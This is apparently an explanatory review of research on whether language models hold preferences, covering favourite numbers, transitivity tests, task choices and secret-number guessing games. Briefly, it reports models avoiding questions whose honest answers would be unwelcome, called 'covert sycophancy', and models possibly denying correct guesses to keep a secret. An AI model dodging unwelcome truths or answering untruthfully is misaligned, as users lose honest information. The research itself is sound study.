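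The instruction named one letter with its probability and called the alternative "the other letter". When the two probabilities were equal, the record led five of the six models to choose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time. They did this by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. All 48 sequences from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, contained exactly five of each letter. Ten coin flips split evenly only 25% of the time, so independent choices would have produced about 12 such sequences.

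Two of the open models did the same with unequal probabilities. With a target of one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, again compared with about 12 expected by chance. The three commercial models instead almost always chose the more likely letter, even though the earlier answers visible to them never included the other one.

A model that gives each answer equally often when it can see its earlier answers may therefore be deliberately evening out the counts, rather than having become indifferent. Vo and colleagues could check their own data for this by counting how often a run of 30 digits includes each digit exactly three times, which seldom happens when the digits are random and independent. Foster did not plant false histories or ask about preferences, so the test with the ten 3s still needs to be done.

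### Do the choices fit one ranking?

Another approach is to check whether many choices fit a consistent order. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If they instead prefer C to A, the three choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits them because every item loses to another.

A model's answers vary between calls, so a single cycle proves little. Researchers usually allow for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

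$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. One call for each pair will produce a cycle about 13% of the time, even though the scores are in order. Evidence about whether a preference is stable therefore has to come from probabilities measured over many calls.

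Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition on those probabilities. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two contests:

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$$

The example meets the condition because 0.88 is greater than 0.73. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the majority choices would still not form a cycle, but the condition would fail by 0.13. A's lead over C should include both A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Bradley–Terry scores always satisfy the condition, as does any other model that gives each item a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every item.

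Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items in pairs. They had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers presented all 1,225 possible pairs in each task in both orders and with four wordings, and labeled the items with random letters.

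They measured the average shortfall from the condition, then simulated 1,000 datasets from the single ranking that best fitted each model's choices. The simulations show how large a shortfall sampling noise alone would produce. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger. It remained so when the researchers analysed each wording and each order separately, so position bias and changes of wording do not explain it. (The simulation uses each item's average win rate in place of its score, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.)

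The violations varied widely in size. For OLMo 3 7B on the sacrifice task, the typical shortfall within a fixed wording and order was 0.092 larger than noise would produce, or about nine percentage points in the average triple. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.0002. Both results are statistically significant, but a single ranking describes Qwen's answers about cities almost perfectly.

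A model with only one ranking can also violate the condition. The condition assumes that noise affects all items alike, but a model may be much less certain about some items than others, such as a city that rarely appears in its training data. Suppose the scores are again 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. Then A beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. The condition fails by 18 percentage points, even though the only ranking is A, then B, then C.

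A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence, because symmetric noise of this kind cannot produce one. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it had a strong tendency to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Several rankings in one model

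Chawla and colleagues propose that such cycles come from mixing several consistent rankings. The idea comes from the study of elections, where majority preferences can be cyclic even if no individual voter's are. Similarly, a model that uses each of three consistent rankings a third of the time could, across many answers, prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
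|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Over many calls, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this cycle, even though the preferences in each row of the table are transitive.

The fitted model allows up to five rankings. Ranking $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, which is the probability that the model uses it for a given comparison, and its own set of scores. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

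$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}} \right]$$

The term $\alpha_k$ is the share of comparisons the model settles as if by a coin flip. Chawla and colleagues include it because models sometimes refuse to compare two people and then say they will pick one at random.

The researchers tested whether the extra rankings were useful by hiding a fifth of the pairs, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on sacrifices and half-lives. The next table shows the effective number of rankings, which is the number of equally weighted rankings that would have the same entropy as the mixture. An asterisk marks fits that the researchers flag as unreliable.

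| Model | Sacrifice | Jokes | City population | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

In eight of the 28 combinations, the mixture contained only one ranking, yet the transitivity test had found significant violations in all eight, including one of about three percentage points for Gemma 4 on the sacrifice task. Multiple rankings cannot explain those violations, so something else, perhaps uneven noise, must have caused them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated between comparisons. The values close to 5 also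 warrant caution because the method allowed at most five rankings and, in tests on simulated data, recovered five less accurately than four.

They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, the online experiment that supplied the sacrifice task. In the largest group of human comparisons, 59%, people protected children and pregnant women. In another 26%, they protected doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the larger group's, with a correlation of 0.68. Several rankings can appear in the human data because different people disagree, whereas a model with several rankings would have to switch between them from call to call.

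That switching could be tested further by asking for all three comparisons in one reply. If the model in the example draws a new ranking for every comparison, its three answers will form a cycle a third of the time. If it keeps one ranking throughout the reply, they should never form a cycle. But a model that can see its first two answers may avoid a cycle just by making the third agree with them, the same difficulty that affects the B-score, so a researcher would have to plant the first two answers here as well.

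### Rankings of facts

Two of the four tasks are factual, so the rankings cannot all be called preferences. A model does not prefer one city to have more people than another. Yet its answers about cities broke the transitivity condition just as its moral judgments did, and in four of the seven models the mixture again found two or more rankings.

DeepSeek-R1 14B was especially inconsistent about Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. The model's main ranking placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated the condition, compared with 5.7% overall. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items structured confusion. In the moral task, by contrast, they interpret the rankings as different systems of value.

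The same method produced the same kind of result for both sets of rankings, so the statistics alone cannot justify calling one set values and the other errors. That distinction comes from the subject of the question. A model could also misread a moral question. If it sometimes took "Which person should be sacrificed?" to be asking whom to save, it would appear to have two opposite moral rankings. Chawla and colleagues write that their components describe behaviour as if it came from preferences, and that they have no independent check on what the components are. They suggest looking for such a check in the models' reasoning text or internal activity.

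Perfectly coherent answers would not establish that a model has a preference. A model that knew every city's population would rank cities by size without contradicting itself, and a model that sorted names alphabetically or always chose the larger of two numbers would be just as consistent. Coherence shows that one quantity governs the answers, but not whether that quantity is how much the model wants something, how large it believes something to be, or where a word falls in the alphabet.

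### Giving the model a reason

The definition in the first section requires that a preference depend on what the options are. A direct way to test this is to change one option and see whether the choice changes too. Foster tested this with an imaginary game in which two players each choose a letter, and the model wins more money if the choices match. Foster varied which letters appeared and which came first.

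When both ways of matching earned the same prize, the models had no reason to favour either letter, and with reasoning turned on they nearly always chose the first one listed. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. When the prize for one match was four times the other, all six models chose the letter with the larger prize in at least 95% of replies, regardless of its position in the list.

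This is poor play because an opponent can exploit a predictable player, but it separates two causes of a choice. Position determined the models' answers when nothing else did, and stopped influencing them once the options differed in a way that mattered. This still doesn't show that the models wanted the money. No one paid them, and a model that had learned how people reason about prizes would give the same answers.

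### What each test can rule out

The table lists the tests by the result that would be evidence of a preference. No test is sufficient on its own, but they rule out different alternative explanations, so a favourite that passed every test would be much harder to dismiss as a habit.

| Test | Result in favour of a preference | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt in independent calls | One answer dominates | An even choice | Every kind of default |
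| Swap the order of the options | The same option wins in both orders | A choice made by position alone | A default tied to the option's name |
| Reword the question or change the scene | The same answer returns | A default tied to one phrasing | Naming the best-known example |
| Compare "prefer" with "at random", earlier answers in view | The favourite persists only under "prefer" | A default that ignores the instruction | A learned habit of answering such questions steadily |
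| Plant different earlier answers | The usual favourite returns each time | Agreement with the visible history | A fixed default that ignores the history |
| Check strong stochastic transitivity | No violations beyond chance | Cycles, and rankings that conflict noticeably | Knowledge of a fact, or a sorting rule |
| Fit a mixture of rankings | One ranking predicts unseen pairs as well as several | A need for several rankings to predict the choices | What the ranking measures |
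| Change what an option offers | The choice follows the change | A choice made by position or label alone | Imitation of how people reason |
| Make the model carry out its choice | It keeps choosing the same kind of task | An answer that holds only while nothing follows from it | A habit that training has built into the choice of tasks |

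## Do models act on preferences over tasks and topics?

If a model always answers 7 when asked to pick a number, its choice doesn't affect what it has to do next. Even a very consistent favourite is therefore weak evidence about what the model would choose if the options required different things of it. To test this, researchers offer models a choice between two tasks and make them do the one they pick. A preference inferred from this kind of choice is called a revealed preference, while a stated preference is only the model's answer to a question about what it would prefer.

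A choice can have a real consequence without reflecting a preference. The shopper who always takes the left-hand can eats that soup, but she has no preference between the cans. Tasks, however, differ in many ways that numbers don't, such as how long or how dull they are, so researchers can check whether a model's choices follow those differences.

### Asking models what they would prefer

The best-known study of stated preferences came first. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome $i$ an average utility $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. The probability that outcome $i$ beats outcome $j$ is

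$$p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, this formula can represent a model that is much less certain about some outcomes than others.

Larger models' answers fitted the formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. The answers were therefore very orderly, but the outcomes were hypothetical, and a model could produce the same order by ranking outcomes according to how good most people would think them. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the answers from both orders of each pair, which hides any position bias.

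### Short tasks and long ones

Wang and colleagues added a consequence to the choice by having the model write its choice on the first line of its reply and then start on that task. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, an old, small model, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026.

In the first experiment, each model made 900 choices between two tasks of the same kind, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The pairs ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160, with smaller numbers for metaphors.

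Wang and colleagues compared how often models chose the short version of tedious and creative tasks. A simple count would be misleading because output lengths differ between tasks; twenty metaphors, for example, take more text than twenty Roman numerals. They therefore estimated how often each model chose the short version at each output length and averaged over the range of lengths. Models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the gap was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, though the latter could be chance (p = 0.10).

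The comparison controls for length, so a preference for writing less cannot explain the gap, but a preference for avoiding mistakes might. Sorting 160 words without showing any working gives a model many chances to make errors, whereas a metaphor is hard to get wrong. A model trained on graded answers could therefore learn to choose the shorter list to avoid errors. Adding a task that is tedious but very easy to get right, such as copying out a list, would help show whether models are avoiding tedium or mistakes.

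### Questions to answer and jobs to do

The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. Of these, 180 came from the question-and-answer website Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. To make them, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to invent a question that each piece might answer. Each model made 900 choices between questions from different categories and answered the ones it chose.

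For nearly every model, leisure came first, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Product recommendations and ethical judgments scored badly with all 20. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 Elo points. Elo is a rescaled Bradley–Terry score in which a lead of $D$ points means a win probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

so a lead of 600 points means winning 97% of the time.

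The leisure result is less surprising than its name suggests. One leisure question, based on an essay about fungi, asked what was so special about them, which could equally be a request to explain a concept, the next most popular category. Also, the language model Llama wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote the rest. The researchers told Llama to imitate the messy style of real Quora users, but some trace of machine writing may remain, and models might favour it. A useful control would be to have Llama invent questions from human essays too.

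Wang and colleagues used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate the effect of each of 15 features while holding the others constant. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how often a question with the feature would beat an otherwise identical question.

| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo points) | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
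| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene language | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". The data don't fully support that name, since a model that answers a different question has not flattered or misled anyone. It may also be avoiding topics that its training treated as sensitive. The models themselves labelled the questions, and they agreed only moderately about which ones involved unwelcome truths.

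The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in nine economic sectors. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical services and tended to avoid real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this when they chose.

The prompt also told the models that some tasks came with reference files, which they would receive later, and then asked them to begin at once. If real estate tasks rely on such files more often than engineering tasks do, the models may have been choosing work they could start without the files.

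### How far models agree

Wang and colleagues compared the models' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The median over all pairs of models was 0.79 for the ten question categories and 0.53 for the nine job sectors. It was 0.63 for individual questions and 0.46 for individual tasks. Two rankings of nine sectors could easily have a correlation of 0.53 by chance, but chance could not produce a median that high across 190 pairs of models. Some pairs still showed no agreement or slight disagreement about sectors.

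This differs from the pattern for long number ranges, where several models each return one number almost every time, but the number varies by model. Agreement between models does not show that their preferences are genuine, because models that learned from similar text and ratings would agree even if each were only repeating what it had learned.

The order of the options affected many of the choices. For some of the models, the table shows the probability of choosing the first option when the model prefers neither, calculated from its estimated position bias.

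| Model | Questions | Occupational tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the question listed second but the task listed first, so even the direction of the order bias depends on what the model is choosing between. Models that reasoned before choosing were much less biased on average.

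The Elo scores adjust for the order in which tasks appear, but when a model's position bias is extreme, its choices provide little information about its preferences. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B would choose one task ten times as often as another if it had no position bias. With its actual bias, it would still choose the less-liked task 96% of the time when that task came first. Nearly all the evidence about its task preferences therefore comes from the few cases in which it chose the task listed second.

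### Does coherence rise with capability?

More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. On questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Stronger preferences explain part of the drop in cycles, because a model that chooses more decisively will produce fewer cycles by chance even if its underlying ranking is no more consistent.

Position bias also creates cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for occupational tasks. With 13 models, −0.25 is indistinguishable from zero. They consider the unfiltered results more representative because a model is incoherent whatever the cause of its cycles. That is reasonable for judging whether a model's choices can be exploited. The filtered results are better for judging whether models have preferences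 among tasks, because a cycle caused by the order of the options has nothing to do with the tasks.

### What models do when nobody sets a topic

Wang and colleagues also tested the models without giving them options. Each model wrote 20 pieces in response to a prompt that began "Write about anything you want", and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the results. It labelled 336 of the 400 pieces contemplative. The next most common tone, whimsical, had 19. The topics varied more. Memory was the most common, with 38 pieces, and attention had 28. By Llama's labels, at least, the models had a strong shared favourite for tone and only a weak one for topic.

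A separate prompt told the models that they had some free time and gave them a command line and web access for up to ten turns. (The paper describes both prompts as offering free time, but only this one uses that phrase.) Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew fractals or programmed Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early. What a model does with free time therefore depends a great deal on the tools it has, unless drawing fractals and writing reflections on stillness have something in common.

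Even a small change in a prompt's wording can affect a model's answer. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave three prompts to three Claude models from 2025, with 100 independent calls for each. The first prompt was an invitation to talk about any topic. The second was a question about what the model would "most like to talk about or work on" if it could select anything, and the third was the same question with the condition "if given complete freedom" instead. Another model then picked five keywords from each reply. The table shows the two most frequent keywords with their counts, and its last two columns compare the lists of the ten most frequent keywords.

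| Model | Any topic | Select anything | Complete freedom | Shared by the first two lists | Shared by the last two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | liminal (31), spaces (29) | consciousness (74), understanding (66) | understanding (84), consciousness (49) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | communication (53), AI (29) | consciousness (80), experience (55) | consciousness (79), understanding (63) | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
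| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | evolution (55), communication (44) | AI (78), creativity (49) | creativity (44), language (40) | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The topics recurred across nearly identical questions but mostly changed when the wording differed more. Tagliabue and Dung see notable overlap between the first prompt and the others, and they point out that Opus 4 often hinted at consciousness without using the word. It may have, but the first prompt gets a model to start talking, while the others ask it to name an interest. If a model responds to the first by talking about tidal pools and to another by saying it would most like to discuss consciousness, it has given two different answers about its favourite topic.

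### Do stated interests guide what models do?

Tagliabue and Dung next tested whether the models would act on the interests they had named. They built a text environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters from imaginary users. One room held letters about the model's stated interests. The others held coding problems, repetitive requests, and criticism of the model. The model saw previews of all the letters and then moved around freely, replying to each letter it opened. In two further conditions, entering a room cost or earned coins, and the terms favoured the criticism room over the interests room by ten to one. Each model had ten sessions per condition.

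The table shows the share of opened letters that came from the interests room. An even choice would give 25%. The last figure for Sonnet 3.7 is calculated from average letter counts.

| Model | No coins | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When no coins were involved, two of the three models read more about the interests they had stated. This agreement between what the models wrote and what they opened is better evidence than either measure alone.

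The coin results are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share near 25% still indicates a strong preference when the preferred room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. But the coins had no other use, and the models started with 200. One payment of 20 let a model read every letter in the room, so it could sensibly have paid once and stayed. The models often misunderstood the rules, and some went in and out of the room that paid the most, collecting coins without opening a letter.

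In *Utility Engineering*, models rank outcomes they would have no part in. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such rankings affect how well a model performs tasks. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings were very consistent and predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing what was at stake.

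Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could have done better, because texts written with a direct appeal to try hard beat texts from the same prompt without it 76.8% of the time. The models did respond to the stakes when winning would fund something harmful. Their texts then won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no stated outcome.

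Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes should not be taken as evidence of motivation. Someone may prefer one charity to another and still write equally good essays for both. Their conclusion does not contradict the findings of Wang and colleagues, whose models chose what they would do. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

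Preferences inferred from models' answers to questions can also fail to predict their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict the outcomes of final rounds, where no later moves could complicate the decision. The predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in how much money the model won for itself.

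Inferring preferences from decisions works better, but still imperfectly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate calls, they estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then looked for the losses from a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions. For example, suppose the probability of illness is 0.2, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed illness has a loss of 10. Diagnosing the illness then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A model with these losses should diagnose, unless deferring has a loss below 0.8.

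The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, while the costs the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. Yamin and colleagues describe the consistency as substantial but imperfect, while Wang and colleagues cite the same study as finding only moderate coherence. Even the higher figures may overstate the models' coherence, because some models deferred almost every time in some conditions, and a very low cost of deferral fits those decisions even if the models weighed no risks. These decisions also reveal preferences in a weaker sense than choices of tasks do, because the patients were not real and the models faced no consequences.

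### Is this only training?

Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, which describe each model's tests, include task preferences inferred from the models' choices. According to Wang and colleagues, these reports cover only Claude models and five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Developers deliberately train models to be helpful and harmless, so a sceptic can say that a model choosing the helpful, harmless task is doing what it learned to do, and that calling this a preference adds nothing.

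Wang and colleagues reply that training does not obviously explain all the preferences they found. Developers want models to do tedious work because customers will pay for it. Developers also have no apparent reason to reward abstract reflection over troubleshooting, or to discourage work in real estate. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent.

The reply shows that developers probably did not intend these preferences, but training could still have produced them. Human writing is full of complaints about dull work, and a model could learn the attitude from it. Training on marked answers could also discourage long lists, as described above. The study had no base models for comparison, so its results do not show which stage of training matters. Researchers could find out by running the tedium test on versions of OLMo-2 from successive stages.

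A preference that comes from training can still be a preference, because the definition in the first section does not depend on where a preference came from. People also get many of their tastes from their upbringing. A more serious worry is that the model may be answering a question other than which task it prefers, such as which task a good assistant would choose.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000, and repeated the test after telling the models to play various characters. An evil character's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the default assistant's (−0.15). Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt made tasks about cheese more appealing. Task preferences therefore depend at least partly on the character a model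 is playing, rather than being fixed features of the network. They may still be quite stable while the model plays its usual assistant, which is the character most people encounter.

### From favourite numbers to favourite tasks

None of these studies measured both arbitrary picks and task choices in the same model, so it is unknown whether one predicts the other. There is slight evidence that a model can have strong preferences among tasks without having a strong favourite number. GPT-5.4 had only a weak favourite from 1 to 100, but it was among the most capable models that Wang and colleagues tested, and such models tended to have the strongest preferences among tasks.

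Comparing 20 models on both measures would be easy, but the two could correlate just because both depend on capability or on how much post-training a model had. Training one model to pick numbers evenly and then repeating the task choices would be more informative. If the model still avoided long lists of Roman numerals, its favourite number and its choice of tasks would have separate causes.

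## Has a model chosen before it writes its answer?

In the experiments on task choice, the model wrote down which task it would do before it began. In a guessing game, any choice it makes at the start stays hidden. A user writes "Think of a number from 1 to 10, but don't tell me", and the model replies that it has one. The user guesses 4 and the model says no. The user guesses 7 and the model says yes. The transcript doesn't show whether the model settled on 7 at the start and compared each guess with it, or never had a number and gave whatever answer seemed likely at that point in such a game.

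### Adding up the "yes" answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with many copies of the same conversation. Each copy began with an instruction to think of an integer between 1 and 10 and keep it secret, followed by a fixed acknowledgement that the model had thought of one. The researchers then asked about a single number in each copy, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked each of 17 models from 2024 and 2025 all ten questions, 200 times per question.

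If a model settles on a number $x$ before the question arrives, and answers honestly, it says yes to $i$ exactly when $x = i$. The ten "yes" rates must then add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1$$

The number may differ between games. A model that picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the other 40% should say yes to 7 in 60% of games, yes to 3 in 40%, and no to every other number.

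| Sum of the "yes" rates | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o (May and November 2024 versions), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Under 0.05 | o1-mini, o4-mini, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 0.205 | o3-mini |
| 0.465 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 0.640 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 0.980 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 1.085 | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) |
| 1.195 | Llama 3.1 405B |

Seven models answered no to every number in all 2,000 conversations. Huang and colleagues suggest that models judge any one guess unlikely to be right and therefore answer no. That can't fully explain the result, because a model that answered yes exactly as often as a guess is right would do so one time in ten, and its rates of answering yes would still add up to 1. For the total to be zero, the model would have to overestimate the odds against each guess. A model might also deny a correct guess because the user told it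 to keep the number secret, which would violate the test's assumption that models answer honestly.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 for numbers from 1 to 10, which is within sampling error of 1 (the standard error is about 0.06). This is probably a coincidence, because a model that had settled on a number would have a sum of 1 for every range, and this model's sum varied widely. It was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, 1.6 for 1 to 5, 2.03 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. For 1 to 2, where any guess has an even chance of being right, the model never said yes.

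When models did say yes, they mostly said it to 7, which people also favour. The August version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. At temperature 0.1, the figure for 7 rose to 89.5% and the sum was 0.985, almost what a player who nearly always thinks of 7 would produce.

A longer game in the same study is weaker evidence. The model thinks of an object, and the user asks up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. In 173 of 200 games, none of the 60 objects on the researchers' list fitted all of GPT-4o's answers. This also happened in 145 of 200 games when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, so most of the contradictions would probably have occurred even if the model had chosen an object.

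### A secret with and without a written record

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." Shkolnikov also supplied the "DONE" reply, and later asked which option the model had chosen. The answers ranged across the ten options.

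Those answers can't be reports of different secret choices. A model's internal state depends on its weights and the text it has processed, and the text up to "DONE" was identical in every run. If the model later answers 3 in one run and 8 in another, the difference came from the random draw at the end.

In the control condition, the prompt also contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov asked for the number listed under the chosen option, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. In a third condition, the model drew an option at random, and the option was recorded in the conversation. Later answers matched the recorded option about 99% of the time.

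The control shows that the scattered answers did not come from models misunderstanding the question or withholding a choice they had been told to keep secret. It is weaker evidence about memory. Shkolnikov writes that the models reliably retained a hidden choice when one existed, but that choice was in the prompt, where the models could read it. No condition included a choice held inside the model but absent from the text, so the experiment can't show whether a model could hold one.

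The argument from identical text rules out a choice that differs between runs, but a model could in principle settle on option 8 every time it reads this prompt. The scattered answers count against that, because a model that had settled on 8 and could report it would have kept naming 8. If every answer had been 8, the experiment could not have distinguished a secret choice from a strong favourite. In an ordinary chat, the model writes its own acknowledgement, and a choice could depend on whether it happened to write "Got it!" or "Okay, I have one". Neither study can detect this, because both fixed the acknowledgement in advance.

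Models can represent a word internally without writing it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word without using it. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that appeared only after this training, and ranked the model's vocabulary by how closely each token matched each pattern. In 17 of the 21 versions, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one pattern. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in similar models the word is readable before the model begins its reply. But training had fixed the word for every conversation, so the models did not choose it themselves.

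### A favourite is not a choice made in advance

Suppose a model names 7 with probability 0.9 when a user asks it to reveal its number. In 100 games, it will name 7 about 90 times. Those games do not differ from the other ten or so until the model samples its answer. Before then, the model has a stable disposition to say 7, just as a loaded die is disposed to land on six before anyone rolls it, but it has not selected 7.

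At temperature 0, the model would name 7 in every game. That makes its answer predictable, but a model that had really selected 7 would also say yes to "Is it 7?" and no to "Is it 3?" GPT-4o seems not to do this. It nearly always gave 7 when Jang, Kim and Lee asked it outright, yet two of the three GPT-4o versions in the guessing game never said yes to 7. The gap is very large, though the wording differed and the versions may have too.

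The fact that the model hasn't chosen a secret number doesn't count against it having preferences. The first section defined a preference as a disposition, and people have preferences before they make the choices that reveal them. For example, someone can prefer window seats without having picked a seat on next year's flight.

### Hangman

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers to different questions agree. The model hosted a game of hangman, in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. After the opening turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five words that fitted the game so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

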